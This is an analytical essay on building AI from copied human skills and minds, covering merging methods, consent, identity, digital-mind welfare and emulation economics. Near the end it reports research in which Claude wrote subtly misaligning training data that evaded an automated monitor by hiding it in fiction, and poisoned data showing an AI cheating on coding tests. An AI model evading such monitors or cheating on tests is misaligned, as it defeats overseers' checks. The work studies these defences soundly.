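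A brain and a language model have even less in common, so no one can calculate a task vector from a physician's brain. But the laboratory can get one by training a copy of its own base model on the physicians' records.

### Joining without merging weights

If the component and the host system have different designs, the laboratory can train the host on the component's outputs, a method called distillation. Researchers similarly trained student models on a teacher model's answers in the subliminal learning experiments. The host learns more from probabilities than from single answers. For example, if a component gives a 70 per cent chance of pneumonia and a 20 per cent chance of a clot in the lung, the host also learns that the two illnesses are easy to confuse. The source could even be a brain emulation, as long as it can answer questions. But the host learns only what the questions elicit,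 and it can also pick up unwanted traits from the answers.

A translator passes on internal activity instead. Engineers run the same cases through both systems, record the activity inside each, and fit a function that turns one pattern into the other. The host can then use information from inside the component before the component produces its output. The strictest version matches each unit in one system to a unit in the other, so a translator between networks A and B only has to swap two numbers. A more flexible translator can combine many units, so the two systems don't need the same number of units. An exocortex would have to learn a similar translation. Translation works only if the two systems represent roughly the same things, because a translator can't supply information that the component never had.

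The laboratory can also leave the component as a separate module. The host AI sends it a case and decides what to do with the answer. Crisostomi describes an intermediate method called MASS, which combines several models but routes each input through the parts most relevant to it.

| Method | Performance | Inspection | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging weights | costs nothing extra to run, but may ruin existing skills | engineers can test the model with and without the task vector, but can't read it | subtract the task vector, if nobody has changed the model since |
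| Training on outputs | works across different designs, but only for what the questions cover | engineers have to test the whole host | go back to an earlier copy of the host |
| Translating | can pass on more than a final answer, if the two systems represent similar things | engineers can record what crosses, but may not be able to interpret it | disconnect the translator and retest the host, which may have come to rely on it |
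| Separate module | keeps the component's skill intact, but costs more to run and fails if the host doesn't call it | engineers can log every question and answer | delete the module, and anything trained on its answers |

An engineer who has kept a component's task vector can remove the component from the merged weights by subtracting the scaled vector (*w* − *k*ᵢ*t*ᵢ). This stops working if someone trains the merged model further, because later changes build on the component's. It also fails after a repair like Lee and colleagues', which filters the averaged changes rather than each model's own. The engineer would then have to redo the merge from the remaining task vectors.

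### Signs of a bad merge

Lost skills are the easiest sign to test for, as long as the laboratory compares the merged model with the original host. Comparing it only with other merged models would hide a loss they all share. The tests should include simple instructions as well as medical knowledge. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites earlier work showing that merging can disrupt how a model handles instruction formats. A medical AI with this fault might reach the right diagnosis but write an essay when a doctor asks for a ranked list.

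Conflicting goals are harder to see. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism, then discover that one meant Leninism and the other Maoism. They also warn that merging could create preferences that neither mind had before. The physicians' component could conflict with the medical AI over when to order a test. If the AI tests patients whose risk is above 5 per cent and the component tests those above 1 per cent, whether a patient at 3 per cent gets the test might depend on the wording of the notes. Engineers can check for this by rewording the same case many times and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

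An unstable merger may work well at one setting and collapse at a slightly different one. When Lee and colleagues merged mathematics and coding at increasing strengths, the existing methods in their comparison collapsed at large values, while their own method got worse gradually. A developer should therefore test strengths somewhat above and below the chosen one. No equivalent test exists for people, and Sotala and Valpola say nobody knows what kind of merging would leave a human mind sane.

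### A method for the physicians' component

The laboratory should keep the physicians' component as a separate module. It can fine-tune a copy of its base model on the records and have the medical AI consult that copy. This avoids damaging the AI's other skills and leaves a log of each answer from the module, which someone can check against what later happened to the patient.

The AI should call the module for every case, and doctors should see when the two disagree. Calling the module only when the AI is unsure would save money, but the AI would miss illnesses that the module could have helped it catch. Suppose the AI alone catches 60 of 100 rare illnesses, and the module would help it catch ten more. If the AI is unsure about only four of those ten, it will confidently misdiagnose the other six and catch 64 in total. The laboratory also shouldn't train the AI on the module's answers, because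 their shared base model would make it easier for hidden preferences to pass from the module to the AI.

The brain recordings don't fit well into any of these methods. None of the 200 physicians is being recorded when a new patient arrives, so the AI has no signals to translate. The recordings could help only during training, for example by marking the detail in an old case that caught a physician's attention. The laboratory should train one module with these marks and one without. If both perform equally well, the laboratory has no reason to keep anyone's neural data.

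The laboratory should also plan for physicians who later withdraw. A single module would have to be retrained on the records of the other 199 physicians after one withdrawal, while 200 separate modules would each learn from too few difficult cases. Ten modules trained on 20 physicians each would be a reasonable compromise, since a withdrawal would affect only one of them, though the AI would have to consult all ten and combine their answers. The laboratory should run the modules on its own computers so that it can delete one, including when a regulator orders it to, without relying on every hospital to delete a copy.

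The modules share a base model, so the laboratory could still merge them later. It could compute a warning score first, then compare a merged version with the modules on new patients. It should switch only if the merged version catches clearly more illnesses, because after merging, doctors could no longer see where the physicians' component and the rest of the AI disagreed.

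## Harm to the people copied and to the minds created

If one laboratory built its model with ten deletable modules, a physician could withdraw from that model. This option would not show that the physician understood what they had joined, and it would not help patients and colleagues who never joined. If a component ever came from a detailed model of a brain, it might also be possible to harm the copy itself.

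### Agreeing to an unknown use

The physicians' forms permit "research use". For the planned medical AI, the laboratory can easily fix this by asking for consent again, naming the product and explaining that it copies a skill. Uses that nobody has thought of are harder to cover. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, suggests that a superintelligent AI might one day rebuild something close to a person's mind from brain scans, medical data, video and writings. The laboratory's files probably hold far too little for a reconstruction, but someone who signs today can't know what later methods will extract from those files.

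A broader consent form would only make a signature weaker evidence of what the physician had agreed to. The laboratory could instead limit consent to named uses for a fixed number of years, and ask again before any new use. It would lose the data of physicians who had died or stopped answering letters, which would hurt research but is a fair limit on it.

Even with separate modules, a withdrawal is fully effective only before hospitals start using them. A hospital that saved 50,000 of a module's answers could train another model on them, and deleting the module would not affect that model. Theft is worse, because a thief can copy a stolen file any number of times.

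Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, consider how piracy could harm digital minds that live by selling their skills. A single theft could ruin a whole set of copies, and stealing the mind itself could amount to kidnapping. Stealing a diagnostic module copied from a physician isn't kidnapping, but the physician can no longer refuse any use of the stolen copy. The consent form should therefore list the copies that the laboratory can recall and state that others may exist.

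### Other people's secrets

Before telling someone a secret, people consider whether that person is careful and whether an enemy might get hold of them. Sotala and Valpola expect such caution to matter much more once an enemy can extract everything a mind knows. An AI sold to hospitals is similarly exposed, since thousands of strangers can question it for as long as they like.

The laboratory can strip names from the patients' notes, but a very rare illness may still identify a patient to anyone who knows the hospital and the year. These are also the cases the laboratory most wants, because other doctors miss them. Its safest course is to ask each of these patients for consent and leave out anyone who refuses, even if that makes the component less accurate.

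The brain recordings endanger the physicians' own privacy. Doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, so a session meant to capture reasoning could reveal an illness that the physician has not told an employer about. More detailed methods can expose more. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, describe an AI decoder that used fMRI scans to reconstruct stories that people were hearing or imagining. EEG is much cruder, but recordings last for decades and decoders improve, which is a good argument for deleting the raw signals after training. (Several American states now have laws on neural data.)

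### Who loses work

Sotala and Valpola describe an extreme version of losing one's job to a copy, an idea they take from the economist Robin Hanson. Once human minds run as software, an employer can pay a worker for the right to copy their mind. If the best contract lawyer is a tenth of a per cent better than the second best and doesn't mind being copied, every employer might copy the best one. The best lawyer would then have millions more copies than the second best.

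The best lawyer benefits from this, while the rest of the profession loses. Similarly, in the invented case, a hospital may need fewer ordinary diagnosticians if the component works, though they were neither recorded nor consulted. Paying the 200 physicians a royalty would be fair to them but would not help the other diagnosticians, so a rule-writer who relies only on consent and payment will overlook most of the people whose jobs are at risk.

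### Whether a copied person survives

The physicians survive the copying of their records, whatever one thinks about personal identity. A proposal to slice up and scan someone's brain is another matter. Chalmers sets out the main views:

- On psychological views, a person continues wherever their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way.
- On biological or bodily views, a person continues only as long as their brain or living body does.
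- On closest-continuer views, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them.

To test whether a copy would be the same person, Chalmers imagines a machine that harmlessly scans the brain of a man called Dave and runs the copy. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it seems natural that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see why killing the original would turn DigiDave into him. This suggests that destructive scanning kills people.

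Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. Replacing 1 per cent seems unlikely to kill him. If he is still Dave after each step, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of his biological brain remains. If the same process took hours, or even seconds, it would begin to resemble destructive scanning, which therefore seems survivable too.

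The two arguments can't both be right, and Chalmers doesn't know which one fails. He leans towards survival but would hesitate before having his own brain destructively scanned, and he considers gradual replacement, as in Moravec's surgery, the safest method. Other philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. A consent form for destructive scanning should therefore say that the procedure may kill the volunteer, even if the copy reports having survived.

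### Albert and Bob

Merging raises the opposite puzzle, because two people become one. Sotala and Valpola imagine that Albert and Bob merge completely into "Albob", who remembers both lives and may well feel that he is both men.

On some psychological views, Albob really is both Albert and Bob, though supporters disagree about whether shared memories are enough or whether the original thought processes must continue too. These views face a logical difficulty, because if Albob is both men, then Albert and Bob should be the same person, yet they were once two people.

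Some psychological theorists avoid this with a no-branching rule, under which people at two times are the same person only if nobody else has an equal claim. Albob is continuous with two earlier people, so he can't be both and is most naturally seen as someone new. Taken strictly, the rule oddly implies that a harmless scan of Dave's brain would end Dave's existence as soon as the copy woke up, although nothing had happened to him. A closest-continuer theorist can reply that BioDave has the better claim to be Dave.

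On a bodily view of personal identity, whether Albert and Bob survive a merger depends on how it is done. Both survive if surgeons wire their living brains together, however much they then share, but if technicians destroy both brains to scan them and then merge the scans, both men die before the merger begins.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about whether their memories, aims and character continue, not about identity itself. This continuity comes in degrees, and more than one later being can have it. On this view, Albert need only ask how much of what he values will last, not whether he will be Albob. He might lose little in a merger that kept both men's aims, but one that kept only Bob's would be almost as bad for him as dying.

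Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing people to merge is equivalent to murder, and whether a merged mind must keep its members' old contracts. They leave both questions open, but each view suggests answers:

| View | Who exists after a full merger | Is forcing it killing? | Old contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Albob, who is both men | no, though it is a grave assault | Albob must keep both men's |
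| No-branching rule | Albob, a new person | yes, of two people | they end, as at death |
| Bodily | Albert and Bob, if both bodies live | only if it destroys a brain or body | each man keeps his own |
| Parfit | Albob, in whom each man partly continues | it depends how much of each is lost | identity doesn't settle it |

Forced merging is a serious wrong under every view in the table, because it takes control of someone's mind without permission. Lawmakers could therefore ban it without choosing a view, but they would have to choose one to decide whether it should count as murder.

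Contracts need a practical rule so that people can't escape their debts by merging. When two companies merge, the new company normally takes on what both of them owed, and Albob could likewise take on Albert's and Bob's debts. Some promises would still clash, for instance if Albert had promised one employer silence about a product and Bob had promised a rival to reveal all he knew. It would be sensible to make both men notify the other parties to their contracts before merging. Sotala and Valpola also ask what happens if Albob signs a contract and then splits. Making both halves liable, as business partners often are, would at least protect the other party.

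### Degrees of merger

Most real cases would fall well short of Albob. Zohny and Savulescu examine what doctors and therapists would owe people who link their minds by choice. Their example is Sarah, who arrives at a therapist's office wearing a band of electrodes. Software recognises her brain patterns for "yes", "no" and "I love you", and her partner hears the message in a copy of her voice. When he imagines holding her hand, her palm grows warm. Zohny and Savulescu argue that people could build all this with existing technology.

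Zohny and Savulescu place such couples on a spectrum. "Connected companions" are at one end, and text and call like any modern couple. A "harmonized pair", slightly more merged than Sarah and her partner, can exchange some thoughts and feelings directly but remain two people. The "singular duo" at the far end are two former individuals with one psychology. A clinician would judge how far a couple has merged by considering how much they share and how quickly, how long the link has been stable, whether each can still disconnect or act alone, whether they need both brains to recall things, and whether they think of themselves as one. A gradual merger may preserve both people, while a sudden one could break so many links with their former selves that it would be "a kind of death".

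A deep link also allows new kinds of abuse. For example, whenever Sarah doubts the relationship, her partner could secretly stimulate her brain to make her feel more attached, and she would take the feeling for her own. One mind might even exclude the other from control over what they jointly say and do. But an interface can record every signal, whereas ordinary psychological control leaves little evidence. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that the law could require makers to show users how the link is being used and to warn them of unauthorised stimulation.

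They conclude that medical ethics, which centres on an individual patient's interests and choices, mostly still works as long as those interests can be identified. If one partner wants to reveal a shared memory and the other doesn't, their disagreement is like one between any couple about something they did together. If one wants to leave, nobody should force that partner to keep sharing experiences. A singular duo with one coherent set of wishes is one patient, although a doctor might be unsure which body should take the medication.

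The hardest cases are those in which merging changes what a person wants. Sarah could leave written instructions to disconnect her if merging altered her deepest values, but the altered Sarah might be happy and refuse. Zohny and Savulescu admit that advance instructions can't resolve this conflict. It is also unclear how anyone can make an informed choice to become a person who will want different things.

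Lyreskog and colleagues, who include both Zohny and Savulescu, had argued a year earlier that existing ideas of group responsibility do not fit linked minds, because an interface might cause an intention in someone without anyone being able to tell where it came from. The two papers are compatible, since a therapist may know whom to treat without knowing whom to blame. The later paper deals only with two consenting people and excludes AI, but its main conclusion applies easily to the invented case. The 200 physicians are still separate people with their own interests, and the laboratory can't excuse itself from the ordinary duties of consent and confidentiality because its technology is new.

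### Suffering inside a computer

Bostrom and Shulman use the term "mind crime" for harm to conscious or otherwise morally significant beings that an AI creates within its own mind. In their example, a digital actor plays a character in agony. The actor may feel fine, as human actors can, but if it prepares by modeling the character in enough detail, the model itself may suffer. An AI that predicts a physician's decisions by simulating her in great detail could cause such suffering by accident. If the AI reported only the diagnosis, its output would not reveal the harm.

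They offer their propositions tentatively, and several bear on copied minds:

- An AI that can give informed consent should not work without it.
- Consent is not enough, because developers could engineer it, or one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".
- Nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.
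- Society needs some way to see what happens inside any computer able to hold such minds, including privately owned ones.

The last proposal would be very intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that looks at everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memory of the visit. People would still have to trust whoever built the inspector, though publishing its source code would help.

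### Emma

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a copied mind might be mistreated. In its thought experiment, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of eager volunteers and combines them into one emulation, Emma. Many of her starting settings are averages across the volunteers' brains. The result is incoherent, much as averaging two mismatched neural networks can destroy the abilities of both. Her thinking begins to resemble dreaming or psychosis only after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and it takes another million or so to become coherent.

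OpenMind then has to make sure that Emma is safe. Engineers let her believe that she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They make unwanted thoughts frightening until she stops having them. They test her loyalty by putting her through betrayal and bereavement. Before the full release, copies of Emma go through about 10 billion subjective years of testing, or 125 million 80-year lifetimes. The company also prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes, which the volunteers probably did not expect.

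Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma: it creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. It may also wrong her in ways that humans can't imagine, because her mind is no longer quite like theirs.

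OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not otherwise exist. Bradley and Saad reply that companies would probably not pay for enough happiness to make up for the harm, just as most farm animals don't get pleasant lives. Compensation also doesn't generally cancel a wrong. If a colleague helped you get a pay rise, it would still be wrong for them to punch you. And pleasure given to the final Emma doesn't benefit the earlier Emmas that the company deleted.

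OpenMind also can't get her permission beforehand, because she can't consent until the process has made her able to. Her consent would also require her to know what was happening, and the safety tests work only if she doesn't. This conflict is the strongest part of the argument, because better engineering can't easily remove it. Engineers might find ways to reduce her pain, but to learn how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching, they have to let her think that.

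OpenMind could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise develop the technology first. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they feared. Bradley and Saad don't claim that Emma's treatment is typical or that ethical testing is impossible. Their story assumes strong evidence that Emma is conscious. Some scientists would dispute this for any emulation, but Bradley and Saad think their argument still holds even if the evidence is much weaker.

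### Would a copy feel anything?

Chalmers argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did, so the person behaves the same throughout. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish when one tiny part changed or fade while the person sincerely insisted that everything looked as bright as ever. He finds both implausible, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

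In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth disputes the opening step. He argues that some neurons appear to fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. He adds that what a brain does is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to separate from what it is, unlike software and hardware in a computer. An algorithm is also the same whether its steps come a microsecond or a million years apart, while living things must keep themselves going from moment to moment. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to the commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he leaves room for conscious machines that are "in some relevant sense alive".

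Chalmers explicitly assumes that exact replacements are possible, so Seth's objection challenges a premise the argument needs. But approximate replacements might be enough, since neurons die throughout life without ending anyone's consciousness. A programmer could also simulate the waste-clearing. Seth would presumably answer that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. The dispute then returns to whether consciousness requires life, which no experiment has yet settled.

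Supporters of integrated information theory have a different reason for doubt, because they hold that consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system act on one another as a whole, whatever program is running. *Consciousness* (2014) argues that a computer simulating a brain would not be conscious, just as one simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around itself. The computer's circuits probably form many tiny units rather than one large one. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. On this theory, someone could create or avoid creating a conscious mind by choosing the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows consciousness to be independent of all the abilities that lead people to talk about consciousness.

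In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reply to the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They accept that a simulation would not be conscious if consciousness depended on chemistry or electromagnetic fields. But they argue that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness, and that anyone who denies it is conscious should say which necessary structure is missing. This is a good answer to people who rely on the water comparison alone, but it works less well against integrated information theory, whose supporters do name a missing structure.

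Kanai and Ma also argue that matching behaviour is not enough, because a gigantic table of stored answers could respond exactly as a person would without any processes like a person's. They want a copy to preserve how the internal parts affect one another, including what happens when someone interferes with them. The laboratory's module learned only from what physicians did, so even people who expect brain emulations to be conscious have little reason to think it contains any physician's experiences.

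*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes theories of consciousness as a "confusing cacophony" and says their supporters partly talk past each other. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) suggests that studying living brains could show which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness, in which case biological and computational accounts need not be rivals.

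### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent gave an 88 per cent chance that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences, and 70 per cent for a machine-learning system such as a language model. But respondents thought the first conscious computer system was more likely to be a machine-learning system (50 per cent) than a brain simulation (15 per cent), because brain emulation is much less advanced. They gave a 20 per cent chance that a conscious computer system would exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. They disagreed about whether such minds would have good lives overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible.

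A larger survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), is less open to that objection. It covered 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher put the chance that some AI already had subjective experiences at 1 per cent, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's answers were similar. Both surveys predate today's leading models, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness.

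The median researcher would want to be 65 per cent confident that an AI has experiences before giving it any moral consideration. Bradley and Saad require only a non-negligible probability. Researchers also gave just a 60 per cent chance that anyone could tell if an AI did have experiences, so a 65 per cent threshold could leave some conscious systems unprotected. Rule-writers could require less certainty for protections that impose little burden, such as a ban on deliberately causing pain, and more for those that impose a heavy one.

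### Parts of minds, and how many

Copying only a skill, rather than a whole mind, would not necessarily prevent these harms, because even half a brain may have ambitions of its own. Zohny and Savulescu recount an experiment on a boy whose brain halves surgeons had disconnected. When each half was questioned separately about his future, one wanted to be a racing driver and the other a draughtsman. It is much harder to believe that the small area responsible for colour vision could be unhappy. Bostrom and Shulman think that any significant degree of consciousness needs a lot of computation and complexity. This would rule out very small components on their own, but not the larger systems they become part of.

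The function of the copied part probably matters too. A circuit copied from the area that recognises shapes gives less cause for concern than one involved in pain, fear or wanting. Diagnostic judgement may involve some of these, if a physician orders an extra test because she dreads missing an illness. A model trained on her records can learn to order the test without dread, but an emulation of the relevant brain tissue might reproduce the dread. Leaving it out may not be simple, because Bradley and Saad expect that disabling Emma's capacity for pain would also damage her ability to function.

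Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, and that a faster computer produces the same experience in less time. On this view, 1,000 hospitals each running a conscious component for a year at ten times human speed would produce 10,000 years of experience. Someone who thinks identical copies add nothing would count far less experience, at least until different patients made the copies diverge.

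Merging minds makes it even harder to count them. A singular duo would say that it was one person, but Zohny and Savulescu note that each half of an ordinary brain may have its own consciousness, only one of which can report anything. Two people can also share experiences and remain two people. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born with connected brains, report what the other sees and tastes, yet Krista can be disgusted by food that Tatiana is eating. The best practical rule is to count the separate sets of interests that can conflict, which makes the Hogans two people. This rule would miss a second subject that can't report anything, so anyone applying it to a merged mind should first try weakening the connection to see whether a second set of wishes appears.

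The laboratory's module is unlikely to have experiences of any kind. But a developer who uses a component taken from a brain emulation should record every copy, how fast it ran and for how many hours. Keeping this record would take almost no effort, and without it nobody could estimate the harm if such components later turned out to be conscious.

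## Dangers to everyone else, and the claim that human parts make AI safer

Copied minds could also harm people who had no part in the copying. The table lists five ways this could happen on a large scale. Each can happen only if all of its steps succeed, so an assessor should examine the least likely step most closely.

| Danger | Steps | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain in ability | a developer adds human skills to an AI; the combination can do new things; it improves faster than anyone can test it | the human part must supply something the AI lacks and couldn't learn more cheaply |
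| Selection for compliant minds | human minds run as software; employers copy the cheapest good worker; minds that accept deletion and merging crowd out the rest | emulations must cost less than every other kind of worker, including ordinary AI |
| Power for whoever owns the copies | an owner finds a loyal mind; copies it into an army, a police force and a civil service; no longer needs anyone else's cooperation | the copies must stay loyal while they do real work |
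| Coerced scanning | a captor seizes someone who knows a secret; scans the brain; finds the secret; uses it | nobody can find a chosen memory in a scan |
| Corrupted sources | an enemy plants a flaw in a source; the flaw passes inspection; it survives training; something sets it off | the flaw must still work in the finished system |

Corrupted sources are a problem already, because ordinary training data can carry the flaw. The other dangers depend mostly on brain emulation.

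### A sudden gain in ability

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an owner of brain emulations could make them more productive through repeated copying and selection. The owner would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teach them by different methods and test them all. The best performers would become the template for the next generation, and the owner would delete the rest to free up computing power. The owner could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the gains would accumulate. If each round raised output by 1 per cent, 70 rounds would double it.

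But a company can follow this procedure without scanning anyone, by copying, training, testing and deleting versions of a capable AI model. A human component therefore causes a sudden gain only if it contributes something the AI model lacks. One possibility is the kind of insight that Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist reach together but neither could reach alone. But merging trained networks sometimes produces a result worse than its parts, and a component trained on experts' work starts from what those experts could already do. In the invented case, catching 70 of every 100 rare illnesses instead of 60 would greatly help patients without endangering anyone else.

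### One worker in every job

A market in copied workers could turn a tiny difference in skill into complete dominance. Suppose that Sotala and Valpola's best contract lawyer, running as software, drafts 1,000 contracts a month and the second best, a tenth of a per cent less effective, drafts 999. Each costs $10,000 a month in computing, and neither objects to copying. Competition among copies of the best lawyer pushes the price of a contract down to the cost of the computing:

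- best lawyer: $10,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10.00 per contract
- second-best lawyer: $10,000 ÷ 999 = $10.01 per contract

At a price of $10.00, the second-best lawyer loses a cent on every contract, so every employer picks the best. If the profession has 5 million jobs, copies of that one lawyer fill all of them.

Sotala and Valpola point out that an emulation's earnings could pay directly for more copies of it, whereas people's earnings don't determine how many children they have. A top lawyer, for example, may have none while someone on the minimum wage has three.

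Employers would first have to detect the difference in accuracy. If one lawyer gets 95.1 per cent of contracts right and the other 95.0, an employer would have to test each on about 380,000 contracts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). No human lawyer could get through that many in a career, but thousands of copies of an AI system could divide them up.

If copies of one person's skill came to dominate a profession, that person's other traits would spread with it. If the copied lawyer misread one kind of clause, every law firm would misread it too, and a client who asked another firm for a second opinion would get the same mistake. A diagnostic component used in every hospital would create the same problem, even if it were slightly better than any physician.

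An emulation's willingness to be deleted could matter more than its skill. Shulman imagines an emulation that doesn't mind deletion. Its owner saves its state when it is alert, starts a copy from that state for each short job, and deletes the copy afterwards. No copy works long enough to get tired or bored. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If the gain is threefold, a compliant lawyer who is 10 per cent worse at the job does 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as much work as the best lawyer, who refuses deletion.

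Sotala and Valpola expect similar pressure in favour of minds that are willing to merge. They compare such minds to bacteria, which readily take in genes from other bacteria because it helps them survive. Keeping a strict genetic identity could even harm bacteria. Minds that traded memories in this way could dominate, and a large part of humanity might stop caring about keeping a separate self.

Cost is the weak point in both scenarios, because emulations would have to become cheaper than both people and AI systems that don't reproduce a brain. If speed rose in proportion to the number of graphics processors, running the Fudan University simulation at normal speed would take about 1.7 million of them, or $3.4 million an hour at an assumed rent of $2 per processor per hour. A hundredfold improvement would reduce this to $34,000 an hour, which would still pay for 170 human lawyers at $200 an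 hour each.

### Superorganisms

Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that an unregulated market would tend to produce them:

1. An owner looks for productive people who would accept deletion. Some share Parfit's view that continuity matters more than identity, so losing a copy made the night before seems to them like forgetting an evening. Others would give up a copy's life for a cause, as a soldier might.
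2. The owner puts copies of each candidate through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software directly, to learn where their loyalties lie.
3. Each copy works for a limited time, then makes way for a fresh copy of the same saved state before experience can change its values.
4. Groups that work this way produce more, outbid other emulations for computing power, and come to make up most of the population.

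A country could ban the practice, but Shulman thinks emulation might double an economy every few weeks. If so, a country with a ban would soon fall far behind countries that allowed it.

He also expects superorganisms to be more willing to fight. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whoever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion. If the surviving tenth could double every three weeks, it would restore its numbers in about ten weeks.

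At home, the owner could copy one saved state billions of times to staff the army, the civil service and the police, with perhaps one officer for every resident. Rulers would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Shulman notes that the same copies could defend a liberal democratic constitution or impose "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

### Hanson's reply

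Robin Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the argument overrates shared values. In nature and in business, loyalty is strong in small groups and weaker in large ones. People who agree completely can still coordinate badly. It may also be hard to separate a mind's values from the rest of it, so copies that adapt to different work could come to hold different values, and detecting this might take a lot of resources. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, and Hanson suspects that adapting them further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

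His best objection concerns learning. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one saved mind, whatever a copy learns on the job is lost when that copy ends. If the copies live longer and specialise, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before its creation, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for computing. That would favour people who accept such terms calmly, but wouldn't require them to be devoted to a group. He concedes that if many workers are copies of the same intensively trained emulation, they will agree on values more easily and coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason for this to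 spread to whole economies.

Hanson's economic argument is the stronger one. Engineers have trouble merging separately trained networks, which supports his point about specialists, and a lawyer whose memory resets to the same morning every day can't follow a long case.

His reply doesn't remove the political danger, and his concession gives more reason to worry about it, because an army is a large group of workers with the same training and a narrow range of tasks. Even if superorganisms never took over the economy, an army's owner would need only enough loyal copies to overpower everyone who objects. Contracts and property rights would offer little protection, since the owner would decide whether to enforce them.

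The main weakness is still the need to reset the copies, because police officers who forget every suspect at the end of a shift are not very useful. The owner could give each new copy written notes, but the notes might include whatever would have changed the last copy's mind. Ordinary AI could also staff such a force, so a ban on human emulations would not remove the danger.

### Coerced scanning

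Sotala and Valpola ask whether joining minds would have military value, for espionage or on the battlefield, and whether this could start an arms race. It plausibly could. A captor who could read a prisoner's brain would not need to persuade the prisoner to talk, so a state that expected its rivals to do this to captured officials would want the technology first.

A captor could not use present methods to extract a secret from a prisoner's brain. Mapping the synapses would kill the prisoner, and nobody could find the secret in the map. Scans of living people are much less detailed, and a prisoner can ruin an fMRI scan by moving.

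Meta's tracking of its employees showed that companies can record people's skills at work without scanning or imprisoning them. The only pressure may be that employees must agree or lose their jobs, but that is a form of coercion companies can use now.

Unwilling sources can also retaliate. A physician whose hospital forced her into recording sessions could make subtle mistakes on purpose, and the laboratory would train its component on them.

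### Corrupted sources

Sotala and Valpola suggest that someone could sabotage an enemy's merged mind by creating a flawed mind to join it. The flaw might be a difference in aims, a false belief, or a defect that makes the merger fail.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with ordinary training data in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to get past an automated monitor like those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, they never deployed the resulting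 models, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, passing a screen doesn't prove that a data source is safe.

Corrupted data can have a stronger effect when it is mixed with clean data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. Their poisoned examples showed an AI cheating on programming tests, each with an unusual instruction that passing was its only goal. A small model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, much the same as before training. The researchers then added clean examples with a normal instruction, so that only 20 per cent of the mix was poisoned. The rate rose to 16 per cent when the model was given the unusual instruction, but did not change when it was given a normal one.

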